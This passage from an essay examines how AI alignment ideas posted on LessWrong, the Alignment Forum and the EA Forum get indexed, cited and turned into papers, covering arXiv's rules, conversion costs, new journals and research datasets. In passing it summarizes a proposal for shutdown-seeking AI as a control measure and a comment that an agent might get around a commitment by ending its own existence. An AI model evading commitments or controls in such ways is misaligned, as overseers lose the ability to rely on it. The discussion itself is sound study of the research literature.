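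No search engine could have led Yudkowsky to unpublished work. Still, the two public texts were more useful together than apart, and readers of either original alone would have missed the exchange that followed. In reply to Yudkowsky's objection, Baumann's post now says that the agent could commit itself to keeping the new goal. In the comments, a critic answers that an agent desperate to avoid threats might get around such a rule, for instance by ending its own existence. Another commenter suggests choosing a surrogate goal that is about as hard to threaten as the things the agent really cares about.

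Forum writers have overlooked academic work too. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* (2026) quotes its author's draft from late 2022, which argued that missing citations on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum led several people to spend time deriving the same results. One example is John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which cited related work in physics and statistics but not similar work in machine learning. Adding forum posts to Google Scholar would not have prevented this omission, since the machine-learning papers were already there.

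### Missing credit

Clear cases of someone losing credit are harder to find. The most instructive one began when two philosophers, Goldstein and Robinson, posted a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* on LessWrong. The paper proposed building AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. If such an AI became able to escape its restrictions, it would presumably use that ability to shut itself down, which would warn its developers that it had become dangerous.

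Two commenters replied that people had proposed the draft's idea before. One was not sure who had been first. The other noted that the draft itself cited earlier work. When Simon Goldstein asked this second commenter for other similar proposals, they said they had not kept track because the idea was not useful. An academic who was fairly new to LessWrong objected that people who say something has been done before should be able to show where.

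Goldstein was asking for the information he would have needed to give credit. The earlier proposals could have been full arguments or passing remarks, and without a reference nobody could compare them with the draft, so we cannot say that anyone was denied credit. But *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) takes up the proposal, and its abstract names two earlier works, one of them Goldstein and Robinson's. A scholar who follows citations back from there will find an earlier forum version only if one of the papers along the way cites it.

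Vague claims to have had an idea first can also discourage people who do write their ideas down. Someone who posted on LessWrong about "shard theory", an account of how trained systems come to have values, gave several reasons for posting less. One was hearing from people who said they had invented the theory long before but did not seem to understand it.

A commenter on *Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) also warned that academic prestige leaves ideas on LessWrong open to theft, but gave no example. Nostalgebraist's logit lens post suggests that researchers will cite a blog post when they know about it and it has a recognizable name.

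### Outsiders who never see the arguments

A former research consultant wrote on LessWrong that when they summarized evidence for decision-makers in industry and government, they almost always left out anything that wasn't in Google Scholar or publication repositories. In a very similar account on the EA Forum, a writer who may be the same person adds that they could not recall ever including a forum post, and that their colleagues probably worked the same way.

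This is the best evidence of the third cost because it describes a routine rather than a single oversight. If a ministry had asked this consultant for a summary on AI risk, the consultant would very likely have left out Christiano's Medium posts. But neither account mentions a summary about AI, or a decision that turned out badly because of such an omission.

Wikipedia has a similar filter. An EA Forum commenter pointed out that its editors require reliable published sources, so many concepts from the forums can't have their own article. This could matter more than the consultants' rule, since many people check Wikipedia first.

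Other outsiders saw the writing and dismissed it. One commenter on Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others could not judge writing with so little connection to code or mathematics. Better indexing would not have helped these people, because they already had the articles.

Outsiders can also get the main arguments from books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling AI. They are more likely to miss the replies, such as the "problem of fully updated deference", an objection on Arbital to Russell's idea of keeping an AI unsure about what people want.

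### Does it matter that academic search misses the posts?

In *Why you should publish your research in academic fashion*, Waschke-Wischedag (2023) told EA Forum users that publishing only on forums and their own websites kept most researchers from ever noticing their work. One defender of the forums replied that almost nobody searches academic databases and even academics mostly use ordinary Google.

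There are good reasons to hold this view. A LessWrong commenter said that ordinary web searches on AI safety topics often put LessWrong and the Alignment Forum at the top, and found posts easier to search and browse than PDFs. The EA Forum defender guessed that a carefully written post gets about ten times as many readers as an academic paper that took the same effort, and thought that most papers have almost no readers. The defender gave no data, but the tenfold guess is plausible for the weeks after publication.

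Informal writing can reach specialists as well. A commenter on Krueger's post, who does neuroscience for AI alignment, had worked full-time in the field for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it. The commenter was fairly confident that many more neuroscientists knew their ideas than would have if they had put the same effort into papers. When the commenter contacted researchers whose papers they had read closely, some replied that the commenter might be the first person to read the paper that closely, apart from collaborators and referees.

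Some repetition may even be useful. *Should you familiarize yourself with the literature before writing an EA Forum post?* leans towards letting people write first and read later. It compares this to "bagging" in machine learning, which trains several models on different samples of the same data and combines their answers. People who think about a problem separately may likewise make different mistakes. A LessWrong user reported that researching a subject first often used up their interest in it and risked replacing whatever was unusual in their original view. The history of surrogate goals fits this argument quite well, since Yudkowsky and Baumann started from the same trick and noticed different problems with it.

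Academics in the EA Forum discussion described their habits differently. One used Google or Wikipedia for the basics, but used Google Scholar to find good research in an established field and then followed the citations. The same academic thought the defender had made the wrong comparison, because an author can publish a paper and also link to it on the forum. A leading expert's attention might be worth far more than that of many casual readers. The defender agreed that this would help a bit, but warned that posts linking to long PDFs tend to lose about 80% of their readers.

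By the end, both thought authors should consider academic publication for work that fits an established field, and the academic agreed that other work should be published as a post. The defender believed only a very small minority of forum writing fits. That seems right for forum writing as a whole and for much of the early theory, which had no obvious journal. It is less convincing for interpretability, which machine-learning conferences accepted by then.

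They also seem to have had different readers in mind. Google works well for someone who already knows the field exists and searches for "AI safety". A decision theorist following citations within philosophy may never search for that term, despite being the person most likely to see what is wrong with a post on updateless decision theory.

Authors can't easily notice such readers. Krueger, a machine-learning academic, recalls that when he urged safety researchers outside academia to publish, they said they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. He asked about the people they didn't know. A commenter added that most of the benefit of publishing goes to others, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain or lose will publish too little. Others replied that papers take a lot of time (the next section has some figures) and that writing them could halve the amount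 of research done on some projects.

The case for pushing forum authors towards academic habits may be weaker now than it was in 2022. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* is by a former advocate of these habits who has become less keen, partly because AI safety has become more academic anyway. That shift helps people working on new problems but does little for a reader looking for a theory post from 2010.

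### Why the total cost is hard to measure

Suppose a 2022 paper contains the main idea of a 2016 forum post and doesn't cite it. A reader can't tell why from the reference list. The author may have had the idea independently and never looked for earlier versions, or may have looked and found nothing. Or they may have read the post and left it out, perhaps because they expected reviewers to disapprove of the citation.

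A citation is also weak evidence that the cited work was read carefully. In the post on related work sections, someone who has reviewed for machine-learning conferences since 2022 reports that many papers flagrantly misrepresent the work they cite or seem to rely only on its abstract. Language models have since made it possible to write a related work section with even less reading.

Testimony has a different weakness. People can report missing something only if they find it later. Manheim can tell us about his paper because he eventually learned of Christiano's work. The worst failures, in which nobody ever makes the connection, produce no testimony.

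A study could do better by looking beyond reference lists. For each of 300 alignment papers, researchers might collect the 20 most similar earlier forum texts (including comments) and the 20 most similar earlier arXiv papers. Annotators who don't know where each text came from would then decide whether any of the 40 already contained the paper's main idea.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) has suitable rules for this, written for checking research ideas against earlier papers. An earlier text counts only if it has the same core problem and core approach, so sharing a topic is not enough. If two annotators disagree, a third judges the pair without seeing their answers. A separate question covers earlier texts that contain only one of the idea's contributions. Manheim's paper and Christiano's piece would probably fail the first test and might also fail the second.

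The arXiv papers are there for comparison, because authors overlook papers too. If they failed to cite 70% of the matching forum texts and 40% of the matching papers, where the idea appeared could explain at most the 30-point difference. Some of that difference would be reluctance to cite blogs, so the researchers would also have to ask the authors, in confidence, what they had known and whether they had searched. Old comments and drafts could help check the answers. Other specialists who had never seen the forum text could also spend an hour looking for it with their usual tools.

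| Author's answer | Do the other specialists find the text? | Likely explanation | Would better indexing have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it | Either way | Deliberate omission | No, unless it made the text seem more respectable |
| Didn't know it and didn't search | Yes | The author didn't look | Probably not |
| Didn't know it and didn't search | No | The author didn't look, and would probably have failed | Only along with a search |
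| Searched without finding it | No | The text was hard to find | Yes |

It would still be unclear how much the author lost by not finding the text. *RINI* (2026) has a method that could help. It compares 180 pairs of AI-generated research proposals. In each pair, the model wrote one proposal with the decisive earlier paper and the other with a paper on the same topic that did not contain the key idea. For the 175 usable pairs, human annotators judged whether the better-informed proposal recognized the connection, gave proper credit and claimed less for itself, or just moved its claim of novelty to some other detail.

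The same experiment with human researchers and old forum posts would give a rough idea of what is lost. If half the researchers dropped or redesigned their projects after reading the post, researchers would be wasting a lot of time because such writing is hard to find. If nearly all of them added a citation and carried on as before, the main loss would be credit.

Even a careful study would have gaps, because some authors would not admit to leaving a source out, and few can remember everything they read eight years ago. It would also miss policy advisers who never saw an argument, since they leave no paper to compare. One commenter in the EA Forum discussion suggested an experiment that would fill part of this gap by having policymakers or similar readers assess material presented either as a preprint or as a forum post.

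## Does turning a post into a paper solve the problem?

Rewriting a post as a paper helps academics find it, but it takes more work than early advocates suggested, and arXiv has rejected some good material. Since 2025, arXiv has also tightened its rules, especially for essays and surveys.

In August 2022 Jan Brauner, an AI researcher, argued on LessWrong that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum could easily go on arXiv. They would then show up in Google Scholar, which would display their citations, and reach people who follow new arXiv papers through newsletters. Brauner expected citations to lead to more citations, because people are more willing to read a paper that others have cited, and some of them will then cite it. Machine-learning papers and Wikipedia articles could cite the work with more credibility, and it would be clearer who had the idea first.

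Brauner thought most LessWrong posts fell below the bar for arXiv. His candidates included Richard Ngo's "AGI safety from first principles" and Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines. Another example, Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power, had reached arXiv more than a year after its release. Brauner thought that if a post already looked like a paper, its author might only need to make a PDF, and submitting it could take less than an hour. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv, said that submitting usually took under 15 minutes and that the moderators had never caused a delay. But Holmes was presumably submitting mathematics written as papers from the start.

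Some authors don't want more readers, though. One commenter pointed out that researchers keep some reports quiet to avoid speeding up AI development.

### What conversion took

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Scott Garrabrant described four ways this happens in a forum post, and David Manheim helped turn the post into a paper. Exam scores can illustrate all four. A school that admits the top scorers also admits some who were just lucky ("regressional"). Scores may track ability for most pupils but not for those at the very top ("extremal"). Coaching in exam technique can raise scores without teaching the subject ("causal"), and some pupils cheat ("adversarial").

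Manheim estimated that turning the post into a paper took him, Garrabrant and several helpers about 100 hours in total. They extended the argument to cover points on which Manheim disagreed, drew diagrams, and rewrote the text in LaTeX, the typesetting system most computer scientists use. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) put *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* on arXiv on 13 March 2018 and revised it three times by February 2019. Manheim counted 7 citations in the first year and another 50 by August 2022.

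At least one of the citations came from well outside AI. arXiv lists the paper under finance and statistics as well as artificial intelligence. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists it on the author page *David Manheim*, along with a 2019 report on financial regulation that cites it. Few economists would have looked on LessWrong, but they already knew the term "Goodhart's law", so their searches could match the paper's title.

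Without the paper, some of those 57 citations might have gone to the post, as happened with the logit lens. Manheim still thought the extra exposure was very worthwhile.

A second conversion gives better figures for how long the work takes. Issa Rice estimated that writing a forum post on why people work on agent foundations took less than 20 hours, not counting most of the reading and thinking. Rice then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper with Manheim, who put in another 20 to 60 and was surprised that the total came to about 150. The paper therefore took at least four times as long to write as the post.

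Manheim thought much of that time had improved the work, because it was spent on new text, figures and citations. He saw no such value in switching to a scholarly style or struggling with margins and diagram software. Those are also the tasks an AI model can most easily take over. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for this kind of work, wrote in 2026 that language models had made converting formats much easier than a year or two before, though authors still had to check the results. The 2022 figures probably overstate how long formatting takes today, but an author still has to work out how an idea relates to earlier research.

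In Manheim's third example, a team turned a series of posts about modeling AI risk into a report. This final step cost a couple of thousand dollars for editing and probably took a few dozen hours, compared with between 1,000 and 3,000 hours for the whole project. arXiv accepted the report even though the team didn't use LaTeX and pasted in screenshots as diagrams. In August 2022, Google showed no citations for this report or for Rice's paper, but both were still recent.

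Turning posts into papers on a large scale would take an unrealistic amount of time. If 5% of the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues counted deserved a paper, and each paper took 100 hours, writing them would take one person more than five years of full-time work.

### Posts that arXiv rejected

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had analyzed "grokking", in which a neural network first memorizes its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule behind them. Their post already had an introduction and a list of contributions, like a paper. After reading Brauner's advice, Nanda printed the post to PDF and uploaded it to arXiv, which rejected it.

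Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, reported that an arXiv moderator seemed to think well of the analysis, and thought the formatting was largely to blame for the rejection. Nanda had been paying someone about $200 to produce a LaTeX version, but arXiv rejected that too, without explanation. The crude first attempt may have made things worse, since arXiv warns people that it will scrutinize their submissions more closely after a rejection. Nanda gave up for the time being and said the experience was evidence against the idea that posting to arXiv was easy.

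In January 2023 Nanda, Lieberum and three others posted a new paper on the research, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it. The paper was a substantial rewrite by a larger team, which took much more work than exporting the post as a PDF.

Steven Byrnes had less success with a long series of posts on the safety of AI that works like a human brain. He hired someone to convert the series into a PDF, but arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Byrnes guessed that the reason might be the single-column format, the lack of LaTeX, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of disciplines with little mathematics. He put it on OSF, an open repository for research, and seemed content with that.

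Authors can't easily predict these decisions. Manheim had no academic affiliation, but he had no trouble with the 2018 paper that he later regretted posting. Another user formatted a Word document to look like LaTeX output, and it was accepted without delay.

The rejections are also relevant to the PDF export that LessWrong's team nearly finished and then shelved. Readers of Brauner's post were keen on it, and several wanted an editable LaTeX file too, so they could change the wording for an academic audience. The team member planned to use Pandoc, which converts between document formats, and expected the LaTeX file to take little extra work. One reader had already written a short script that did roughly the same job and had used it for about six months. Someone later asked when the feature might arrive and got no answer.

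Hendrycks doubted that automatic export would satisfy arXiv's moderators, so the feature might mostly help authors who put PDFs on their own websites.

### What arXiv accepts, and from whom

Hendrycks wanted the forums' best work on arXiv, but as a rule of thumb he advised against submitting anything that had taken less than 300 hours. Moderators had told some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, so he expected most people's first research project to fall short. He recommended the Computers and Society section for conceptual and philosophical pieces. He said work on deep learning should use a major conference's layout and go under machine learning, vision or language, not only under artificial intelligence.

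His 300-hour rule looks too strict. Rice's paper took about 170 hours at most, leaving out the earlier thinking, and arXiv accepted it.

Instead of peer review, arXiv has volunteer experts check that a submission is original research of interest to its section, with professional language, a fairly neutral tone and carefully prepared references. They don't give feedback. Authors can appeal a decision, but arXiv sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper first. According to *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv usually declines opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work.

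*Moderating principles* (2022), by the longtime moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language, explains how one person applies such rules. A submission qualifies if it answers a specific question, reviews other papers systematically, or describes a dataset that anyone can use. The answer need not be new, interesting or even correct, since this moderator leaves that judgment to reviewers. arXiv's general policy is stricter and lets moderators decline work that lacks novelty or significance. A two- or three-page sketch of an idea doesn't qualify without results, even if a workshop has published it, though a more detailed proposal might. The moderator also typically rejects papers that connect language with a very distant subject, because working out whether they made sense would take too long.

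By these standards, a post that proves something about idealized agents has a good chance of being published as a paper. Paul Christiano's first posts on approval-directed agents would have been harder to publish, because they argue for a design without testing it.

Wei Dai's 2010 repair to updateless decision theory would have been hard to post on arXiv by itself, because arXiv rarely accepts comments on work that isn't on arXiv. If the original theory had been there, Dai could have posted the repair as a second version at the same address, and anyone who found the theory would have found the correction with it. On LessWrong the two are separate posts, so a reader can find the theory and miss the correction.

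Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required review articles and position papers to pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors submit them. Authors must send proof, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. The Decoder reported that arXiv was reacting to a flood of such papers, many of them AI-generated. According to 404 Media, arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of old rules more than a change of policy, so it could already reject some conceptual essays before then.

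| Kind of post | Its chances in arXiv's computer science section |
|---|---|
| Proof or experiment | Good, if it looks like a research paper |
| Proposal without results | Poor, unless the author has worked it out in detail |
| Survey of a debate | Needs peer review first |
| Essay arguing for a position | Needs peer review first |
| Short correction to another post | Poor |

Carlsmith's report reached arXiv before the rule. If Ngo submitted "AGI safety from first principles" today, a moderator might class it as a position paper, and a suitable journal or conference would then have to accept it before arXiv would.

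arXiv has also tightened its rules on who can submit. It can require people posting in a section for the first time to get an endorsement from an author with enough recent papers in that area. The endorser checks that the work suits the section but doesn't review it. Many authors used to be able to skip this step because they had an academic email address, but since 21 January 2026 that alone is no longer enough.

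Independent forum authors lose little from this change because most of them had no university address to use. It's a bigger nuisance for someone like a philosopher who wants to submit a first paper on decision theory to the artificial intelligence section and knows nobody who posts there. Brauner offered in 2022 to endorse people or help them find an endorser, and such help is more valuable now.

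arXiv also tells endorsers to support only authors who are submitting their own work. This complicates a suggestion that came up repeatedly on LessWrong, which was to have one person convert and submit the best posts for everybody. Holmes believed that submitting for someone else was possible but would probably attract heavier moderation. A paid helper can still do the formatting and leave the submission to the author.

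Authors who let an AI model do the conversion also risk invented references. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), arXiv will ban authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of faults such as these. Forum posts often have no reference list, so the model would have to build one from links and incomplete mentions of sources, and the author would need to check every entry.

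Other repositories are easier to get into. Besides OSF, one commenter recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy archive, because its moderation is milder, and *Moderating principles* suggests Zenodo for fields that have no good archive of their own. OSF and Zenodo both register DOIs, so databases such as OpenAlex can index the work. But an author who uses these repositories instead of arXiv won't reach the people who browse arXiv's new papers every day.

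### Is the time better spent on research?

David Krueger's 2023 post "Publish or Perish" argued that safety researchers should submit their work to machine-learning conferences, not just post preprints. Researchers he had urged to do this told him that they didn't know how to write such papers and had no time to learn. He half-jokingly concluded that funders should require "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and judge. He also suspected that staying unpublished protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled turns up to criticize the work or overtake it.

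Several commenters disputed the idea about competition. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, whereas journals often charge for access. Another thought it more likely that people find academic writing boring and so exaggerate how burdensome it would be. Krueger replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, and that incentives can affect people without their noticing.

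One commenter thought the time spent writing conference papers could halve the research done on some projects, and that the papers might also change which projects people chose. The commenter compared alignment to climate science, where modelers should mostly talk to other modelers in their own jargon. In the commenter's view, people who enjoy writing for a wider audience will do so anyway, and academics such as Krueger will carry good ideas into computer science departments. But climate modelers publish their jargon in journals that other scientists can search, which weakens the comparison.

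Another commenter, who writes for both forums and journals, thought many forum posts were not clear enough, and that authors who wrote them more carefully would need much less extra work to produce a paper. This commenter also warned that authors can feel they are making progress while repeating work they have never heard of, which a reviewer would quickly notice. They recommended starting with arXiv papers, which bring many of the benefits without the burden of peer review, although the author gets less feedback.

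Rice's 89 hours come to a little over two weeks of full-time work. A researcher could reasonably spend that on the one or two ideas a year that matter most to people in other fields. Somebody who posts every week can't spend that long on every post, and tying all funding to papers would probably discourage small, useful posts such as corrections.

Rewriting can also remove things that some readers want, such as the author's doubts and failed approaches. The comments aren't carried over either. Manheim estimated that people had spent about fifty hours discussing Garrabrant's Goodhart post. The paper includes Manheim's own objections, but readers who find it on arXiv won't see the rest of the thread beside it. A link from the paper to the post would mostly fix this and would take almost no effort.

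### The ILIAD proceedings and the Alignment Journal

Some researchers have tried to create venues that suit forum work better. ILIAD is a conference on alignment theory that first met in Berkeley in August 2024, with about 120 people. Its organizers later published nine of the papers as a first issue of proceedings. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, they called the quality good but said it was "silly" that the issue had taken more than eight months. They had asked each author to review two other submissions chosen at random, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise.

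For the second issue, tied to the 2025 conference, the organizers aimed to finish within two months and offered to pay reviewers. They accepted manuscripts in any format, including the Markdown that forum authors use, and promised to convert them. They also planned to have Google Scholar index every accepted paper. Authors could submit work they had already published and publish it again elsewhere afterwards. For a good enough paper, these terms remove nearly all the obstacles that Nanda and Byrnes met.

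The proceedings' website doesn't host comments, because the organizers had nobody to moderate them. They suggested that authors post a link on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum for discussion. When a reader asked for the website to link back to those threads, the organizers liked the idea but wanted to let each author decide.

They also asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a second abstract giving the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Daniel Herrmann wrote one for Abram Demski's paper on whether updateless decision theory is "reflectively consistent", which roughly means that an agent using it wouldn't choose to replace it with another theory. In the original abstract, Demski credits Wei Dai's 2009 LessWrong post, so anyone who finds the paper in a database can trace the theory back to the forum. Demski also notes that the first proofs on this question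 weren't published until 2025. Herrmann warns that the mathematics is dense, that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and that the proofs may seem "anticlimactic". On a forum, readers would have to look for such warnings in the comments.

Reviewing for the second issue cost about $850 a paper, including $100 for the extra abstract. The organizers had worried that authors and reviewers would argue over these abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

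Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay drew on this experience for the Alignment Journal, which they announced in 2026. They planned to keep the reviewer abstracts and raise the pay to roughly $500–$2,000 a review. Under one possible schedule, a reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for delivering a standard review a week early, or $1,500 for delivering an excellent review two weeks early and writing the abstract. Every article would have a DOI, and the journal would have an ISSN, which Scopus requires.

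According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal was taking papers only by invitation in early September 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. It wants claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. These can be theorems, failed attempts at formalization, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Its topics include decision theory, agent foundations and moral philosophy, all common on the early forums. Vanessa Kosoy is a senior editor and Christiano is an adviser, so the journal should have no trouble finding people who know the older posts.

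The editors will still decline some forum writing, including agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and surveys without deep synthesis. While the scope was still being decided, a reader asked whether they would take very speculative philosophy. The founders replied that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new technical journal. Their caution is understandable, but it excludes a good deal of early alignment theory.

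The journal also sets a demanding test for old ideas, since each article should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. But it doesn't require strict novelty, and it welcomes insightful synthesis and translation between fields. Someone could submit a modern account of a neglected forum theory, with credit to whoever posted it first.

An earlier forum post shouldn't disqualify a paper. The ban on prior publication covers only journals and conferences, and the editors will consider a substantially expanded version of a paper published in either. Authors may have more trouble with the requirement to put each submission on arXiv, PhilPapers or one of three other repositories first. arXiv accepts position papers in computer science only after peer review, but the journal requires the preprint before it reviews a paper. The editors therefore make exceptions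 for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow, and ask authors to explain this in a note.

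## Have bibliographies and datasets brought the material together?

Rewriting posts as papers one at a time is slow, but a bibliography or dataset can cover thousands of documents without changing them. People have built several for alignment. The broadest combines forum posts, papers, blogs and Arbital articles in one download, though its public copy seems to date from November 2023. None of these collections includes the text of comments.

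### A bibliography made for donors

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) announced a list of about 930 works on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Jess Riedel, who later co-founded the Alignment Journal, and Angelica Deibel wanted to help donors judge research organizations by their output. They also hoped others would build on the list, for instance by writing a review of the field and keeping it current.

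They chose what to collect largely to serve the first aim. They tried to collect every paper, book and report that 17 organizations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They didn't attempt full coverage for the other 570 or so, which included older work, research from elsewhere and all the blog and forum material in the collection.

Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was written for researchers, dealt substantially with safety, and was motivated by concern about transformative AI, even if the text never mentioned it. They left out papers that somebody would probably have written without that concern. This generally excluded work on self-driving cars but kept papers on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI.

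They set a very low bar for quality, and anything arXiv would take was good enough. Blog posts also had to be notable in the community already. This was a sensible way to limit the work, but it makes the list a poor place to discover a good post that few people noticed.

Riedel and Deibel kept the list in the reference manager Zotero, with tags for technical work, for "meta" work such as forecasting and governance, and for rejected and borderline items. Readers could download a spreadsheet of the list as it stood on the day of release. For anything newer, they had to write to Riedel and Deibel, because Zotero's website had no way to export the library.

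Entering references was easy because Zotero could produce a full entry from a DOI or arXiv number in one click, and from a title in two or three. The compilers spent their time corresponding with authors and deciding where each paper belonged. In the EA Forum comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel called it a personal side project and said that neither compiler had technical expertise in the field. The compilers had tried following citations from paper to paper, but this turned up too few new papers per hour, so they relied on reference lists in review articles and asked organizations what they had published.

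Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, noticed that the list had one 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks, with co-authors from DeepMind, but lacked another from the same year with four times as many citations and no DeepMind authors. Riedel agreed that the method favored safety organizations, especially small ones, because they tended to answer emails. Riedel added the missing paper but expected to remove it at the next yearly review, reasoning that Hendrycks would have written it regardless of transformative AI. Steinhardt answered that about half of DeepMind's papers on the list would then have to be removed too, and Riedel said that most of them would.

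Steinhardt also worried that judging a paper by its motivation rewards branding. He thought work on mathematically verifying neural networks would have qualified easily if MIRI had published it, while similar work by university researchers might not. Riedel conceded that an explicit link to transformative AI made a paper's relevance much easier for a non-expert to see. Forum authors with no organization behind them have a related problem, since nobody sends in a list for them.

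Other people used the list. Larks, who writes an annual review of AI safety charities, thanked the compilers for listing papers that would otherwise have been easy to miss. Kirchner and colleagues started their 2022 collection from the list. *RAFT* (2021), a test of how well AI systems classify text after seeing a few examples, used the list's inclusion rules almost word for word as instructions for one of its tasks.

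### What 161 forum posts can show

A commenter on LessWrong asked the compilers whether a machine-readable citation system on the Alignment Forum would help them. They replied that 161 of their 358 web items came from three forums: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. They also warned that their way of choosing web content had been "pretty random".

By "random", the compilers meant haphazard. They included posts that they happened to come across and thought notable, so we can't generalize from these posts as we could from a hundred chosen properly at random, where every post has a known chance of selection.

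Two people who were mainly collecting formal research found at least 161 forum posts worth listing, but their sample can't be used to estimate what share of alignment research appeared on forums. Even the split between the Alignment Forum and LessWrong means little, because everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and the count may partly reflect which site's link the compilers saved. Coverage was certainly thin, as the 106 Alignment Forum posts equal about 5% of the 2,138 that Kirchner and colleagues collected 15 months later, though the forum had grown in the meantime.

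Including web content could reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from the safety organizations in 2019 and only 50 in 2020, but when they included web content, 2020 had the higher total. Research might have been moving onto blogs, the pandemic might have delayed papers, or the newest papers might just have been harder to find. They couldn't tell which explanation was right and advised readers not to draw strong conclusions.

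They said a citation system on the forum would be extremely helpful if they tried to cover blog posts fully in 2021. They would first have needed a way to choose among the posts, and they suggested using votes and comment counts because their data had no citation counts for forum posts. There is no sign that this expansion happened. A reader later asked whether the database would be updated again, and GreaterWrong's copy of the discussion shows no answer.

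### A search site with data from 2020

A Zotero library is tedious to browse. In August 2021 Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that made software for researchers, launched a search site for the database. According to the announcement, *AI Safety Papers*, Gooen built the site in a few weeks. Visitors could search papers and blog posts together, click an author or tag for more, and read summaries from the Alignment Newsletter beside many entries.

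One early visitor tested the site and reported that a search for their own surname worked at once. But they couldn't find a list of tags, a search on their current research topic returned nothing useful, and a well-known OpenAI blog post was missing. They liked the design and the summaries but couldn't think of a use for the site, except perhaps to promote their own article. Another reader was glad to see Alignment Forum posts included and planned to recommend the site to newcomers.

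The site may never have received new data. Its newest entries at launch were from December 2020, eight months earlier. Gooen expected Riedel and Deibel to update the database every several months, "depending on interest", and invited others to take over the site because he would be busy. Someone later asked for papers from "the past couple of years" and offered to help find them, but no reply follows.

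Gooen (2026), in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, announced that he was leaving for Google DeepMind and that QURI would have no full-time staff. The announcement lists three projects that QURI will keep running and two that it will close, but AI Safety Papers isn't in either group.

### StampyAI's dataset

The Alignment Research Dataset has lasted better. It began with a 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues, whose forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, calls the dataset the project's primary output. Volunteers at StampyAI, who also run the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, later took over the dataset and rebuilt much of it to improve the quality of its contents and collect new articles automatically.

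*AI Alignment Research Dataset* describes a collection of 14,271 documents. The sources include the Alignment Forum, Arbital, AISafety.info, arXiv, 17 blogs and organizational websites, and transcripts from YouTube channels. A program downloads each blog in full. Volunteers also add individual documents by hand, and anyone can suggest one.

For most of the collection, a program visits a source, extracts the text of each page and checks that fields such as the title and date contain valid values. Every record has an identifier, source, title, list of authors, date, web address and full text. Some also have votes, tags and the date of the latest edit. A user can download everything or just one part, such as the LessWrong posts, and search it offline. Someone interested in "context disaster", for example, could check every document for both that term and "misgeneralization".

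The dataset takes "selected posts" from LessWrong and the EA Forum. The description doesn't include the selection rule, which is a serious omission for anyone measuring how much each forum contributed. It also doesn't specify whether the software removes duplicates, so an essay by Paul Christiano might appear twice, once from Arbital and once from the Alignment Forum, with different identifiers.

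The format has a field for the number of comments on a post but none for their text. A user could see that Wei Dai's first post on updateless decision theory drew well over a hundred replies but couldn't read any of them.

StampyAI published about 440 megabytes of files. Forum posts are a large part of this collection, with 165 megabytes from the three forums compared with 117 from arXiv. These sizes depend on what the volunteers chose to include, so they are a poor measure of the field. Arbital takes up less than four megabytes, but this copy was a useful backup because it predates LessWrong's import of Arbital by more than a year.

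In April 2025, the public copy on Hugging Face was still listed as last updated on 16 November 2023. In a 2026 discussion of the Claude-built database described below, someone working on the dataset confirmed that this copy was out of date. They said they had hesitated to update it for reasons that now seemed "silly", and called themselves the main bottleneck. They recommended using the code instead, although it also needed work.

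The best-known tool built on the dataset is a chatbot from the AISafety.info volunteers, which finds relevant passages and writes an answer with links to them (the next section covers such tools). Its makers planned regular automatic updates, so the chatbot may have had newer material than the public copy of the dataset. The chatbot also suggests follow-up questions that people have already answered on AISafety.info. Training a language model on the dataset is riskier, and the volunteers warn that its LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk.

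### Collections built by language models

By 2026 a newcomer could use a language model to do most of the sorting that had taken up Riedel and Deibel's time. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* came from a former quantitative trader who was about a month into learning the field and couldn't easily find papers that used a particular technique or included a useful dataset. The idea was to compress each paper into a short record, so that an AI working on a specific problem could go through all the records and pick out the papers worth reading in full.

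Following citations from a starting list produced around 8,000 candidates. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read, summarized and tagged the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about AI safety. The compiler began with a more expensive version of Claude and switched to a cheaper one, which did about 70% of the work.

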